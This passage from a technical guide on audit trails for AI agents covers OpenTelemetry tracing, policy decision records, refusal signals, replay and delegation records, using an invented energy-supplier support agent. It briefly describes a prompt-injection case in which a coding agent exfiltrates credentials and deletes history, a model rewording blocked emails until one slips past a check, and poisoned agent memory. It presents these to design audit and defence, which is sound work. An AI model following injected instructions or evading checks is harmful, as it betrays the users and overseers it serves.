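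*OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, an entry in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue of open-source projects, dates the new repository to May 2026. A June copy of the repository's front page shows "No releases published" and has only "TODO" in the space for the schema's address. Wang (2026) confirms in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions in June so they could be versioned separately, and that on 21 August they were still in Development with no official release. The claim that they are stable probably comes from mistaking the move for a release. Business Tech Navigator also lists a tool-status attribute, `gen_ai.tool.status`, that does not appear in *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of attributes. The conventions may have been released since August, so a team starting now should check the repository.

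Because the conventions are unfinished, attribute names can still change. Version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, and OpenTelemetry said existing libraries should keep emitting their old version unless a user opts in to the new one. Two of the supplier's services could therefore use different names for the same fact. The supplier can fix the version each service emits, record that version with the data, and translate old names when records reach the store. To catch drift, it can also check emitted telemetry against the conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) describes doing this with a tool called Weaver.

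The biggest gap for an audit trail is policy evaluation. OpenTelemetry has no attribute for a policy's version or verdict, and none of its nine standard operation names is for a policy check. The closest match is the evaluation result, which can have a label such as "pass" or "fail" but is mainly for scoring the quality of replies.

One proposal to OpenTelemetry would record whether a security check returned allow, block, warn or ask, with "ask" covering human approval. Another would extend the evaluation event to show that a system considered alternatives, such as allowing or blocking, and which it selected. It would deliberately omit the policy's logic and the reason for the decision, which an investigator would need. Neither proposal's attributes appear in the project's list. Until similar attributes are added, a deployer has to define its own span for policy checks, which the conventions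 permit because they allow custom operation names.

### The two requests as traces

The trees below use OpenTelemetry's operation names where they exist. The supplier defined the names `check` and `approval` and the attributes `result`, `outcome` and `action`. The two token counts are for input and output, and `finish` is the reason the model stopped. The trees leave out the contents of emails and most fields of the decision records.

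```
Trace 4bf92f35...0e4736 (Marian Hobbs)

invoke_agent support         10:02:11-10:09:44  customer=Marian Hobbs
│                                               outcome=delivered
├─ retrieval customers       10:02:12-10:02:13  query="M. Hobbs" accounts=2
├─ check input               10:02:13-10:02:14  result=allow
├─ chat                      10:02:14-10:02:20  tokens=2910/640
│                                               finish=tool_calls
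├─ check send_email          10:02:20-10:02:21  result=block action=email-1
├─ chat                      10:02:21-10:02:25  tokens=3580/410
│                                               finish=tool_calls
├─ check send_email          10:02:25-10:09:39  result=allow action=email-2
│  └─ approval               10:02:25-10:09:38  approver=Joan Pell
├─ execute_tool send_email   10:09:39-10:09:41  action=email-2
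│  └─ accept (mail service)  10:09:40-10:09:41  accepted=true
├─ chat                      10:09:42-10:09:43  tokens=4020/30
│                                               finish=stop
└─ check output              10:09:43-10:09:44  result=allow

Trace 0af76519...80319c (Keith Lowry)

invoke_agent support         11:30:04-11:30:09  customer=Keith Lowry
│                                               outcome=refused
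├─ check input               11:30:04-11:30:05  result=allow
├─ chat                      11:30:05-11:30:06  tokens=1150/45
│                                               finish=tool_calls
├─ check look_up_account     11:30:06-11:30:07  result=block
├─ chat                      11:30:07-11:30:08  tokens=1210/38
│                                               finish=stop
└─ check output              11:30:08-11:30:09  result=allow
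```

The model calls are the same five as in the bare log, but the spans around them explain what was unclear there, including the seven-minute gap and the failed lookup. A check blocked the first draft, email-1, which has no sending span. Email-2 has an approval, a sending span and an acceptance from the mail service.

A blocked tool call has no `execute_tool` span because the tool never ran. A service that traced only the operations OpenTelemetry names would therefore have no span for either block. The Lowry trace would be two model calls under an agent span, and would look much like an ordinary conversation.

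### Whether a refusal is an error

Every OpenTelemetry span has a status, which the software can leave unset or set to "ok" or "error". Dashboards usually calculate error rates from it, and alarms depend on those rates. The designer must decide what status the Lowry request should have.

An argument for marking a refusal as an error is that the customer did not get what he asked for. Engineers look at errors first, and many systems keep every trace that contains one while discarding most of the others, so the mark makes refusals more visible and their traces more likely to remain. The argument against is that the check worked as the supplier intended. Engineers who receive alarms about correct refusals may learn to ignore the alarms, or feel pressure to loosen the policy.

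The effect on a dashboard depends on the numbers. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests a day, of which 50 fail and 300 are correctly refused.

| Situation | Error rate if refusals count | Error rate if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| A database fault causes 50 more failures | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| A faulty policy refuses 2,000 more requests | 23.5% | 0.5% |

If refusals count as errors, the database fault raises the error rate by only a seventh and is easy to miss. If they don't, the fault doubles the rate, but the faulty policy doesn't change it, even though a fifth of the customers have lost their service.

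A separate attribute for the outcome avoids the choice. The supplier can label each request as delivered, refused or failed, and set an alarm on each rate. Snowflake's gateway for AI traffic makes a similar distinction for tool calls, whose statuses include "completed", "error" and "denied by policy", according to the company's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway*.

With that attribute in place, "error" can mean only that something malfunctioned. If the check on account lookups timed out and the service refused Keith Lowry as a precaution, the check's span should have the status "error" and the request should have the outcome "refused". Someone has to make this choice explicitly, because some software blocks an action by raising an exception, which a tracing library may automatically mark as an error.

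The count of refusals should come from the root span. The first Hobbs draft was blocked, but the customer still received her history, so a dashboard that counted blocks would report one refusal too many.

### Where traces break

A trace can break even when requests carry a standard header. Dynatrace, a monitoring vendor, attributes many broken traces to components that drop headers they don't recognize, and expects components to pass on `traceparent` because it is a standard. That holds only for components that support the standard, and the supplier's own code can still fail to pass the identifiers from one step to the next.

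| Break | How it shows |
|---|---|
| A component drops the header | The trace stops early, and a second trace begins with a step that should never come first, such as sending an email |
| A component forwards the header without writing a span | The next service's span hangs directly from an earlier one, and a known stage is missing |
| A parent span never reaches the store | Its children refer to a parent that doesn't exist |
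| A service mixes up the contexts of simultaneous requests | One trace contains two customers' identifiers |
| A sender leaves the header out of a queued message | The worker's trace has neither a parent nor a link to the request |
| A service obeys a flag of 00 | All spans below a certain point are missing |
| Clocks disagree | A child starts before its parent, or an email precedes its approval |
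| A retry reuses the first attempt's span | One unusually long span has a single result, and the number of attempts is unknown |
| Services use different versions of the conventions | A query finds only some of the calls, although the spans are there |

The first break is easy to overlook because nothing fails. Dapr's *W3C trace context overview*, the documentation of a toolkit for connecting services, states that Dapr creates a new trace identifier when a request arrives without one. If the header disappeared on the way to the mail service, the supplier would have two separate traces, one ending when the agent sends the email and the other beginning when the mail service accepts it. An investigator could join them using the key email-2 if both services recorded it. A regular search for traces that begin in the mail service would find the break before anyone needed the evidence.

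## Recording policy decisions and refusals

The trace of Marian Hobbs's request shows that a check blocked the first draft of her email, but the entry `result=block` doesn't identify the rule, the text checked or the reason. Those facts belong in a decision record, the structured record of one policy evaluation. The record's trace and span identifiers connect it to the rest of the request.

### The fields of a decision record

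| Field | Contents | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Subject judged | The message, proposed action or output, with its identifier and the customer and agent behind it | What was the decision about? |
| Input fingerprint | A short value computed from exactly what the evaluator received | Is this the draft that went out? |
| Policy identifier and version | The rule, in the version then in force | Which rule applied that day? |
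| Evaluator type and version | Rule engine, classifier, language model or person, with the version and configuration of any software | Could a software update explain the result? |
| Score and threshold | A classifier's score, and the score at which the service acts | Was it a close call? |
| Result | Allow, block, modify or escalate | What should the service have done next? |
| Reason code | A fixed label such as `OTHER_CUSTOMER_DATA` | Why? |
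| Approver | The person who decided, if one did | Who took responsibility? |
| Time | The start and end of the evaluation | Did the decision come before the action? |

The fingerprint comes from a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value. Changing one character of the email changes the fingerprint, and there is no practical way to write a different email with the same one. The service must arrange the data identically each time. Otherwise, one email could get two fingerprints because one program put the recipient before the subject and another put it after. When the result is "modify", the record needs a second fingerprint for the altered version.

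The audit record needs a separate field for the evaluator because one check can contain several evaluators. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) proposes a design in which ordinary code compares every tool call with a plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that the code flags. If the model clears a flagged call, the record should still show that the code flagged it. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a system that puts each tool call through six checks in a fixed order and writes an audit record for every decision. One check limits how often an agent may call tools, and another searches the arguments for injected instructions. Unless the record names the check, a harmless call that exceeded the rate limit could be mistaken for an attack.

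Some systems reuse old verdicts. *ElephantBroker* (2026), which describes software for running agents, reports that the software's firewall returns a saved verdict in under 5 milliseconds when it has already evaluated the same tool with the same arguments. The record of a reused verdict should point to the original evaluation and the policy version it used, because the policy may have changed since then.

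Reason codes must stay the same over time so that people can count and compare them. Free text is unsuitable for this. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to display the explanation that comes with a refusal but not to parse it in software, because the wording can change.

In *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, Sharma and Shah (2026) propose a policy layer that attaches reason codes and denies any action whose status is ambiguous, for instance because two rules conflict. Such a denial should have its own code, because the user may be able to fix the problem when a rule forbids an action, but somebody has to repair the policy when two rules conflict.

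### The support agent's records

The second draft's approval takes two records, one for the rule that escalated the draft and one for Joan Pell's later decision to approve it. The identifiers and shortened fingerprints are invented.

| Field | First draft blocked | Second draft escalated | Second draft approved | Lookup refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | D-101 | D-103 | D-104 | D-207 |
| Subject | Send email-1 | Send email-2 | Send email-2 | Look up Edith Crane's account |
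| Customer | Marian Hobbs | Marian Hobbs | Marian Hobbs | Keith Lowry |
| Input fingerprint | 7c1e… | b94d… | b94d… | 21fa… |
| Policy | `own-data-only`, version 4 | `email-approval`, version 7 | `email-approval`, version 7 | `own-account-only`, version 2 |
| Evaluator | Rule engine 2.3 | Rule engine 2.3 | Person | Rule engine 2.3 |
| Score and threshold | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
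| Result | Block | Escalate | Allow | Block |
| Reason code | `OTHER_CUSTOMER_DATA` | `APPROVAL_REQUIRED` | `APPROVED_AS_SHOWN` | `NOT_ACCOUNT_HOLDER` |
| Approver | None | None | Joan Pell | None |
| Decided at | 10:02:21 | 10:02:25 | 10:09:38 | 11:30:07 |
| Follows | None | D-102 | D-103 | None |

D-102, which the table omits, records that `own-data-only` allowed the second draft. It follows D-101, so a reader can trace the approval back to the original block.

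The fingerprint b94d… covers the recipient and contents of email-2. If the span for sending the email has the same fingerprint, the email that went out is the one Joan Pell approved. "Not applicable" is better than an empty field, because an empty field could also mean the service lost the value.

### Six kinds of refusal

Keith Lowry's refusal came from a check on a proposed action. A customer could receive the same short apology for at least five other reasons.

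| Kind of refusal | Example | What the record should add |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines | The model says it won't explain how to bypass an electricity meter | The model version, and how the service recognized the reply as a refusal |
| An input filter blocks | A check rejects an abusive message before the model receives it | The filter's version, score and threshold |
| An output filter stops a partly delivered answer | A reply breaks off after two sentences | The text that the customer had already received |
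| A check denies an action | The agent may not look up Edith Crane's account | The proposed tool and its arguments |
| A person rejects | Joan Pell turns down a draft | Her identity, her reason and the draft she saw |
| A timeout denies by default | Nobody reviews a draft before its deadline | The deadline, and the people whom the service asked |

Suppose Joan Pell had gone home at ten o'clock and Marian Hobbs's second draft had expired. The supplier would have withheld a history Hobbs was entitled to see, only because no supervisor was on duty. Keith Lowry, by contrast, was never entitled to the account he asked about. If the supplier logged both cases as "refused", an engineer who wanted fewer refusals might loosen the access rule, when the remedy for Hobbs's case was a second supervisor.

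The single label would also wrongly suggest that somebody had considered the draft. For the interrupted reply, it would wrongly suggest that the customer received nothing. If the two sentences the customer did receive contained another customer's address, the supplier would have a disclosure to deal with.

### How model providers signal a refusal

When a refusal happens on the provider's side, the deployer has to tell from the response what kind it is. The main signals from two providers are listed below.

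| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The model declines in its own words | Ordinary text | Text in the field `message.refusal`, or ordinary text |
| A provider's filter intervenes | Stop reason `refusal`, usually with a category | Finish reason `content_filter` |
| The model proposes an action | Stop reason `tool_use` | Finish reason `tool_calls` |

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists one more form of refusal, an HTTP 400 error when the input fails a validation check. Anthropic's products also report refusals differently. In a batch of requests, a refused request counts as "succeeded". In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents, a refused turn can have the stop reason `end_turn`, which elsewhere means a normal finish, so developers must also check a second field.

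Anthropic's refusal categories cover cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, and other harms. Some refusals never receive a category. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work can trigger most of the categories, so a refusal is not evidence that the customer meant harm. The supplier should store the provider's category unchanged next to its own reason code, and use a separate code for refusals without a category.

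A refusal in the model's own words is the hardest to detect. OpenAI's API reference *Chat* defines `message.refusal` as the refusal message that the model generates. But *The refusal in the API is always null*, a 2024 post on OpenAI's forum, shows a reply in which a model declined to explain how to build a bomb. The apology was in the ordinary text field, the refusal field was empty and the finish reason was `stop`. One old exchange doesn't establish how current models behave, but a deployer shouldn't treat an empty refusal field as proof that the model complied. To count these refusals, the supplier would need a classifier to read the replies, and the classifier would make mistakes.

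When a service streams a reply, it sends the text piece by piece as the model writes it. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the stop reason is empty when the stream opens and arrives in a later event. If the connection fails before then, the deployer has some text but no stop reason. Anthropic tells developers to discard partial output after a refusal, but the audit trail should still record whatever reached the customer's screen.

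Automatic fallback can hide a refusal. A deployer can ask Anthropic to retry a declined request on another model within the same call. In the documentation's example, Claude Fable 5 declines, Claude Opus 4.8 answers, and the finished response has the stop reason `end_turn` and no refusal details. The refusal is recorded only in a content marker, which gives the category, and in a list of attempts in the usage data.

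For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic may send later turns of the conversation straight to the second model. Those turns have no marker, because no model declined them. A service that logged only the text, stop reason and total tokens would have no record of the refusal or the change of model. The supplier therefore needs to store the model it requested, the model that replied and the full list of attempts.

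OpenAI can also return moderation results with a chat reply, if the deployer requests them. The input and the output each get either a result, with flagged categories and scores, or an error. An error means the check failed to judge the text, so a service that recorded only whether the text had been flagged would record a failed check as a pass.

None of these signals covers an action that the deployer's own check denies. The provider's response to the Lowry request would look like any other proposal to call a tool, because the provider's work ended before the check ran. The supplier has to record the denial itself, along with any rejections and timeouts in its approval system.

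### Allowed decisions and retries

Software makes it easy to record only blocks, which is tempting because most decisions are "allow" and few people will ever look at them. Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that evaluates rules written as code, can send a log of its decisions to another server. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* explains how to write a rule that drops unwanted entries, and its first example discards every request that one policy allowed.

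Harm may come from actions that every check allowed. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a developer asks a coding agent to summarize reported problems in a project. One report contains hidden instructions. The agent follows them, reads the developer's cloud credentials, sends them to an outsider and deletes the project's history. It uses the developer's permissions, so the log contains only tool calls that look legitimate. An audit trail that recorded only blocked actions would be empty. Records of the allowed decisions would at least show which checks examined the outgoing request, what information they received and which rule let it through.

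Recording allowed decisions also helps the supplier find missing checks. The database search that returned Malcolm Hobbs's account has no decision record. If the supplier records every decision, the missing record means that no check examined the search, and the supplier can fix that.

Linking blocks to later retries matters because repeated attempts make it more likely that a prohibited email will get past an imperfect check. Suppose a classifier misses one prohibited email in twenty, and a model keeps rewording a blocked draft. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one of ten versions gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. If the tenth version passed, a log without links would show nine blocks and an apparently unrelated email. Marian Hobbs's second draft was a proper correction, but a reader can confirm that only by comparing it with the first.

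Retries are also a normal part of using these services. After a refusal, Anthropic suggests removing or rephrasing the turn that caused it, or trying another model. Providers sometimes supply their own link between the refused request and its retry. AWS describes a token that comes with certain refusals from Anthropic's models, which the deployer can send back with the retry within five minutes. However, the token is meant to reduce the price, and it is missing in some cases, for example when the first request read nothing from a cache. The supplier should therefore generate its own link, such as the "Follows" field above.

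If Keith Lowry starts a new chat an hour later and asks for Edith Crane's address, the service won't link the request to his first attempt. An investigator can find both attempts by searching for the customer and the requested account, if the subject recorded for each attempt includes those details.

### Rules and classifiers

A rule engine such as Open Policy Agent produces a record that is fairly easy to interpret later. A classifier's record needs more context.

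| | Open Policy Agent | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The full input, with a list of any erased or masked fields | The text or a fingerprint of it |
| Policy version | The revision of each bundle of rules in use | The prohibited categories and the threshold for each |
| Evaluator | Labels that identify the running copy, which can include its version | The model version and configuration |
| Result | Whatever the rule returns, such as "true" | A score, and the outcome of comparing it with the threshold |
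| Reason | Identifiers of the rules that evaluated successfully, if their authors assigned any | The category that the classifier flagged |
| Same input later | Same result under the same rules and data, unless a rule consulted something outside, such as a clock | Possibly a different score after an update |

Suppose a service blocks messages that score 0.80 or more for abuse. On Monday a message scores 0.78 and passes. On Tuesday, after a classifier update, the same message scores 0.83 and the service blocks it. Keeping the old classifier and lowering the threshold to 0.75 on Tuesday would also have blocked the message. A record containing only the policy's name and "block" doesn't show which change caused the block.

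Configuration can matter as much as the version. *Parallax* (2026) reports tests of one security system for agents under two configurations. The default blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest blocked all 280 attacks, but also 18 of the 50 legitimate actions. A block under the strictest configuration is therefore much weaker evidence of an attack than one under the default, so a reader needs to know which configuration was active.

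OpenAI's moderation results include the name of the moderation model and a score and yes-or-no flag for each category, but no thresholds. A deployer that relies on the flags can record only that OpenAI applied some threshold. If the deployer applies its own threshold to the scores, it can record that value and explain the result later.

Sharma and Shah accept that some checks will depend on classifiers whose behaviour is uncertain. They require only that the same score always lead to the same action.

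### What the Aegis test shows

Recording every decision need not slow the service much, according to results from Aegis, a firewall for tool calls built by Nian and colleagues. Aegis intercepts each call, extracts the text from its arguments, scans it for signs of risk, applies the policies and writes a protected record. Over 1,000 consecutive interceptions, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. Marian Hobbs's request took seven and a half minutes and included two checked tool calls, so Aegis would have added around 17 milliseconds.

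The firewall blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set. It produced six false positives on 500 benign tool calls, a rate of 1.2%.

The timing result is more useful because it shows that a service can check a call and write a detailed record in far less time than a model takes to reply. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) reports 39.8 milliseconds for one policy validation in its system, Omega. That is nearly five times the Aegis delay, though the two systems do different work and nobody has compared them on the same machines. Aegis intercepted the calls one after another, so the test doesn't show how long the delay would be if hundreds arrived at once.

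The attack result supports a much weaker conclusion. A firewall that stopped only 94% of such attacks would still have about a one in twenty chance of stopping all 48. That calculation also assumes that the 48 attacks resemble those a real service would face, which may not be true because somebody selected them.

Six false positives in 500 benign calls is compatible with a true rate from about 0.4% to 2.6%. A service with 10,000 benign tool calls a day could expect between 40 and 260 wrong decisions a day. The benign calls were database queries, file reads, requests to other services and text processing, so a support agent that mostly sends emails might have a different rate.

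Scores for similar systems can easily depend on the test. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes another system that intercepts tool calls. It gave the right verdict in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that its developers had assembled. Adding four optional rules for compatibility with the benchmark raised the figure to 97.0%, a difference of six scenarios. The default policy in *Parallax* reached its score only after testing had exposed missing rules, such as one to protect files that contain passwords.

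Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their own tool and that independent replication would strengthen the case. They also haven't carried out a complete audit using Aegis records. The test therefore shows that writing such records is feasible, but not that an auditor could reach a sound verdict from them.

### When the service cannot write the record

If the supplier's log store fails at 10:09, just as Joan Pell approves the email, the service can either hold the email until the store recovers or send it without a record.

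Open Policy Agent keeps answering requests even when it can't deliver its decision logs. It sends the logs to a remote server in periodic batches, and the caller doesn't wait for them. If the server rejects a batch, Open Policy Agent requeues it and retries after increasing delays. An operator can also limit the number of decisions logged per second, and Open Policy Agent discards log entries above that limit. By contrast, Vault, HashiCorp's store for passwords and keys, refuses any request that it cannot write to at least one audit log once an administrator has turned on audit logging.

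An attacker can exploit either choice. If the service keeps running when it can't log, they can flood it and act while it discards records. If it stops, they can shut it down by filling the disk that holds the log. The choice also affects how much an ordinary fault disrupts the service. If the supplier's agent stopped whenever the log store was slow, customers couldn't even ask about opening hours.

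The supplier can decide for each action whether it may proceed when its record cannot be written. A reply about opening hours can proceed, with a local counter of missing records so that the gap is visible later. A refund or an email containing customer data should wait until the record is written. To reduce stoppages, the service can treat a record as written once it is saved to a local disk and copy it to the central store afterwards. It would then lose records only if the machine failed before copying them.

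The service can stop an action when an audit write fails only if it writes the decision record before it acts. In the sequence that Sharma and Shah propose for tool calls, the audit entry comes last, after the tool has run and the service has checked its output. If that write failed, the email would already have been sent. The supplier needs to write one entry recording the decision before the action and another recording the outcome afterwards. If only the second write fails, the first still shows that an email was due to go out, and an investigator can check with the mail service whether it was sent.

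Teams should test this behaviour before they depend on it. *AgentTrust* has 13 automated tests to confirm that its system fails safely when a component breaks. The supplier could add a test that disconnects the log store and then tries to send an email.

### Replaying a decision

Replaying a decision means giving the stored input to the same version of the policy and comparing the new result with the recorded one. An investigator would take four steps to replay the block on Marian Hobbs's first draft.

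1. Retrieve the stored draft and the other facts that the rule used, such as her account number. Recompute the fingerprint to confirm that this is what the check received.
2. Load version 4 of `own-data-only` into rule engine 2.3, on a machine that cannot send email.
3. Supply the original answers to any questions that the rule asked of other systems.
4. Compare the result and reason code with record D-101.

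The first step needs the draft itself, because nobody can turn a fingerprint back into an email. The supplier must also keep every old version of its rules, because a version number is useless without the rules it refers to. It must keep the data those rules used too, such as the list of supervisors who may approve emails.

The third step matters when a rule depends on something that changes. Suppose a rule checks the approval system to see whether an approval is still valid. If the investigator ran the rule again in December, the system would return the approval's status in December, not its status when the decision was made. Open Policy Agent can use a field called `nd_builtin_cache` to store the inputs and outputs of functions whose results vary.

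If that field makes a log entry too large to send, Open Policy Agent removes the field and sends the rest, so the decisions that relied on the most outside data are the most likely to lose it. Masking can also make a replay inaccurate. If the supplier masked account numbers before storing the drafts, the replayed rule would find no second customer in email-1 and might allow the email. Open Policy Agent lists the fields it masked or erased, so the investigator can at least see that the logged data differs from the original.

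Rerunning the recorded policy on the recorded input checks whether the recorded decision follows from them. A match doesn't show that the input was accurate or that the service carried out the decision. If the results differ, an input may be missing, the policy version may be wrong, or somebody may have altered the record.

The supplier can also run old inputs through a proposed new rule to see which individual decisions would change, but this doesn't show what would have happened next. For example, if the new rule had blocked Marian Hobbs's second draft, the model would have written a third, which no stored record contains.

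A classifier is harder to replay than a rule. If the supplier runs the classifier itself, it can keep the old version, although small numerical differences between machines could still push a borderline score across the threshold. If a provider runs it, the old version may no longer be available. The investigator can then check only whether the service applied the threshold correctly to the recorded score.

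Replaying the language model is harder still, because its output varies from one run to the next. The provider may also change the software around the model without changing the model's name. OpenAI used to offer a `system_fingerprint` field to help developers notice such changes, but now marks it as deprecated. With Anthropic's automatic fallback, the model that answers can also depend on whether an earlier turn of the conversation caused a refusal within the past hour. If the investigator left the tools connected, a replay of the Hobbs request could send her another email.

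Sharma and Shah recommend recording the context in enough detail that nobody needs to replay the model. The service would keep every document it retrieved and every filter it applied. If it summarized anything to fit the prompt, it would also keep the original text and the version of the summarizer. An investigator could then see what information the model had when it acted. In the Hobbs case, that record would show both customers' payments in the prompt for the first draft, even if the model left out Malcolm Hobbs's payments in a rerun.

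## Following a request through tools, other agents and other organisations

In the example so far, one agent has handled each request, and the energy supplier's own systems have written most of the records. Suppose the supplier now splits the work between two agents. The support agent still drafts Marian Hobbs's email and waits for Joan Pell's approval, but then hands the email to a dispatch agent, which sends all the supplier's mail through an outside mail company.

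The dispatch agent also has a standing instruction from Ruth Askew, the billing manager. On Monday she told it to send a reminder to every customer who owes money, with a copy to whoever pays the bill, and she approved the wording in advance. While handling Marian Hobbs's account history, the dispatch agent finds that she owes £40. It sends her the history, then a reminder with a copy to her landlord.

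### Why a trace does not show authority

Both emails belong to the same trace because Marian Hobbs's message led the support agent to call the dispatch agent, and that call led to both emails. But she never asked anyone to write to her landlord. Suppose the supplier has a rule that an agent acting for a customer may email only that customer. The copy to the landlord breaks the rule if the agent sent the reminder on Marian Hobbs's authority, but not if it acted on Ruth Askew's. The trace is the same in both cases, so no one can tell from the trace whether the copy broke the rule.

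The missing fact is the delegation, by which one person, agent or service authorises another to act for it. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) argue that causes and authority form separate structures. A trace can contain several delegations, and one delegation can cover many traces, as Ruth Askew's instruction covers those of every customer in debt.

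The proof takes a set of events *E*, a set of delegations *D*, and a relation *R* that assigns each event to the delegation under which it happened. If nothing recorded in the trace depends on *R*, changing *R* leaves the trace unchanged, so nobody can recover *R* from the trace. With six events and two delegations, there are 2⁶ − 2 = 62 possible assignments if each delegation is used at least once.

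The paper's first worked example doesn't illustrate this. It assigns six actions to two delegations, once by trace and once by tool, but the two assignments are identical because the actions in the first trace are exactly the ones that use Google Drive. The proof doesn't need the example, but it assumes that no recorded attribute reveals the delegation. In practice, the wording of the reminder would suggest that it came from billing. An investigator could often guess correctly, but a guess is a poor basis for deciding whether somebody broke a rule.

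### What a delegation record adds

Mishra and Sharad's schema requires seven fields for every event: the time, an event identifier, a delegation identifier, the principal (the person who originally gave the authority), the agent, the tool, and the type of action, such as "read" or "share". Trace identifiers and the parent delegation's identifier are optional, but the supplier needs the parent delegation's identifier whenever one agent passes work to another.

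A gateway, software through which the agents' tool calls pass, writes these records. For the two emails it would work as follows.

1. When Ruth Askew gives her instruction on Monday, the gateway creates delegation DEL-7, with her as principal and the dispatch agent as the holder.
2. When Marian Hobbs makes her request, the gateway creates DEL-31 for the support agent.
3. When the support agent hands over the email, the gateway creates DEL-32 for the dispatch agent, with DEL-31 as its parent.
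4. When the dispatch agent calls the mail company, the gateway checks the delegation, attaches it to the record and translates the mail company's own name for the operation into "share".
5. If a call arrives without a delegation, the gateway records "unknown" instead of leaving the field empty.

The chain of responsibility for each email then looks like this, read from the sending back to its origin.

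| Email | Trace alone | Trace with delegation records |
|---|---|---|
| Account history | Mail company ← dispatch agent ← support agent ← Marian Hobbs's request | Mail company ← dispatch agent (DEL-32) ← support agent (DEL-31) ← Marian Hobbs |
| Reminder | Mail company ← dispatch agent ← support agent ← Marian Hobbs's request | Mail company ← dispatch agent (DEL-7) ← Ruth Askew |

An investigator can now search for DEL-7 and find every reminder, whatever trace it belongs to. A search for DEL-31 and its descendants finds everything that any agent did on Marian Hobbs's authority. A session identifier would not be enough, because a retry may start a new session, the second agent has its own session, and a session identifier does not show that one authority came from another.

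The delegation identifier still doesn't show what the delegation allowed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes the authorization scopes in its record of a call between agents, along with the caller, the agent called, the parent span and the outcome. The supplier should store the terms of Ruth Askew's instruction with DEL-7 so that an auditor can tell whether it covered landlords.

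*SARC* (2026), a framework for governing agents, limits a second agent's authority to what every delegation above it allows. It also requires the first agent's trace to include the second's full attribution. If the support agent's trace contained only "dispatch agent sent the email", a reader would again be unable to follow the chain.

The gateway has to create the identifiers itself, because a faulty agent could otherwise record its actions under somebody else's authority. The problem in the example is harder because the dispatch agent holds two valid delegations at once, and a gateway that checks only their validity can't tell whether the agent has chosen the right one. The supplier can reduce the risk of a wrong choice by running each delegated task in a separate session with its own credential.

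A delegation record also does not show what the principal wanted. If hidden instructions in a document caused the support agent to email a stranger, the record would list that email under DEL-31 too.

### How Mishra and Sharad tested their scheme

One paper simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents, and compared its scheme with three ways of inferring delegations from ordinary telemetry. According to its results table, which its text partly contradicts, grouping events by trace recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events when agents worked in several tools in parallel, and 4% when agents often retried failed steps. The typical delegation was split into 35 causally unconnected pieces in the first simulation and 55 in the second.

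In a third simulation, in which agents created other agents, grouping by trace recovered a median of 100%, but only because the simulation happened to put each delegation in one connected trace. Grouping by time window had a median of 100% in all three simulations, but the measure does not penalise including events from other delegations. Putting every event into a single group would also score 100%.

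Mishra and Sharad acknowledge that the test's design guaranteed the delegation records a perfect score, because the gateway that writes the identifiers also supplied the correct answers. The score applies only to calls that pass through the gateway, a share the simulation set at 80%. An employee who calls the mail company directly from a laptop leaves no delegation record, although a gap in the expected records may reveal the call.

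A smaller test used real tool calls and produced about 70,000 events. The extra fields increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes and added at most 0.29 milliseconds of delay to 95% of calls. Mishra and Sharad expect the overhead to grow in a large deployment. The tests give good reason to distrust grouping by trace and suggest that delegation records add little overhead, but they don't show how complete such records would be in a real company.

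### When several agents share one account

Kubo's *We Couldn't Reconstruct What an AI Agent Did to Our Kubernetes API* (2026) is a first-hand account from a team running an AI agent on K3s, a small version of Kubernetes. Kubernetes is software that runs programs across a group of machines, and its audit log can record every request to change them. The team saw signs that the agent had done something to the system, so they checked the log for an unintended change. It showed only that a certain service account, an identity for software, had made a call at a certain time.

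The team found two causes, the first of which was the level of detail in the logs. Kubernetes can log nothing, metadata only, metadata with the request, or metadata with the request and response. At the metadata level, the log shows that an agent updated a program's settings, but not which setting it changed or to what value. Kubo says many installations use something close to this level to save storage.

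The second cause was that several agent tasks shared a service account or reused a token, so the log listed them all under the same name. The team could log more detail and give each agent its own account from then on, but neither change would add the missing information to old entries.

This is one company's description of its own systems, but anyone who runs Kubernetes can check both settings. Separate accounts alone would not have solved the supplier's problem, because the dispatch agent would have sent both the history and the reminder from its own account, which identifies the agent but not the person it acted for. The delegation identifies that person.

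### What passes between the steps of a long task

An investigator may also need to know where an agent got its information. Suppose Keith Lowry tells the support agent that he manages Edith Crane's account, and the agent saves this to memory. A week later, another session retrieves "Keith Lowry manages Edith Crane's account" and treats it as a fact from the customer database. A log of tool calls would show the lookup that followed, but not that it was based on Lowry's own claim.

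*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) recommends making a record whenever information moves between the prompt, the session's history, the agent's long-term memory and the outside world. It identifies eight such transfers.

| Transfer | What happens | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A web page, file or tool result enters the prompt | Its source, the tool call that produced it, a fingerprint, and labels for trust and sensitivity |
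| Context assembly | The service loads instructions, tool descriptions and memories | A fingerprint of each, and the decision to admit each memory |
| Compaction | A summary or placeholder replaces older turns | The identifiers and user instructions kept or dropped, and a pointer to the full transcript |
| Memory write | The agent saves something for later sessions | The source passages, their labels, the writer, the authority behind the entry, and the result of any verification |
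| Consolidation | The service merges several memories | The original entries, their authority, and any entries now superseded or revoked |
| Action | A tool changes something outside | The tool, its arguments, the inputs behind them, the time, the approval, and how often the agent has used that approval |
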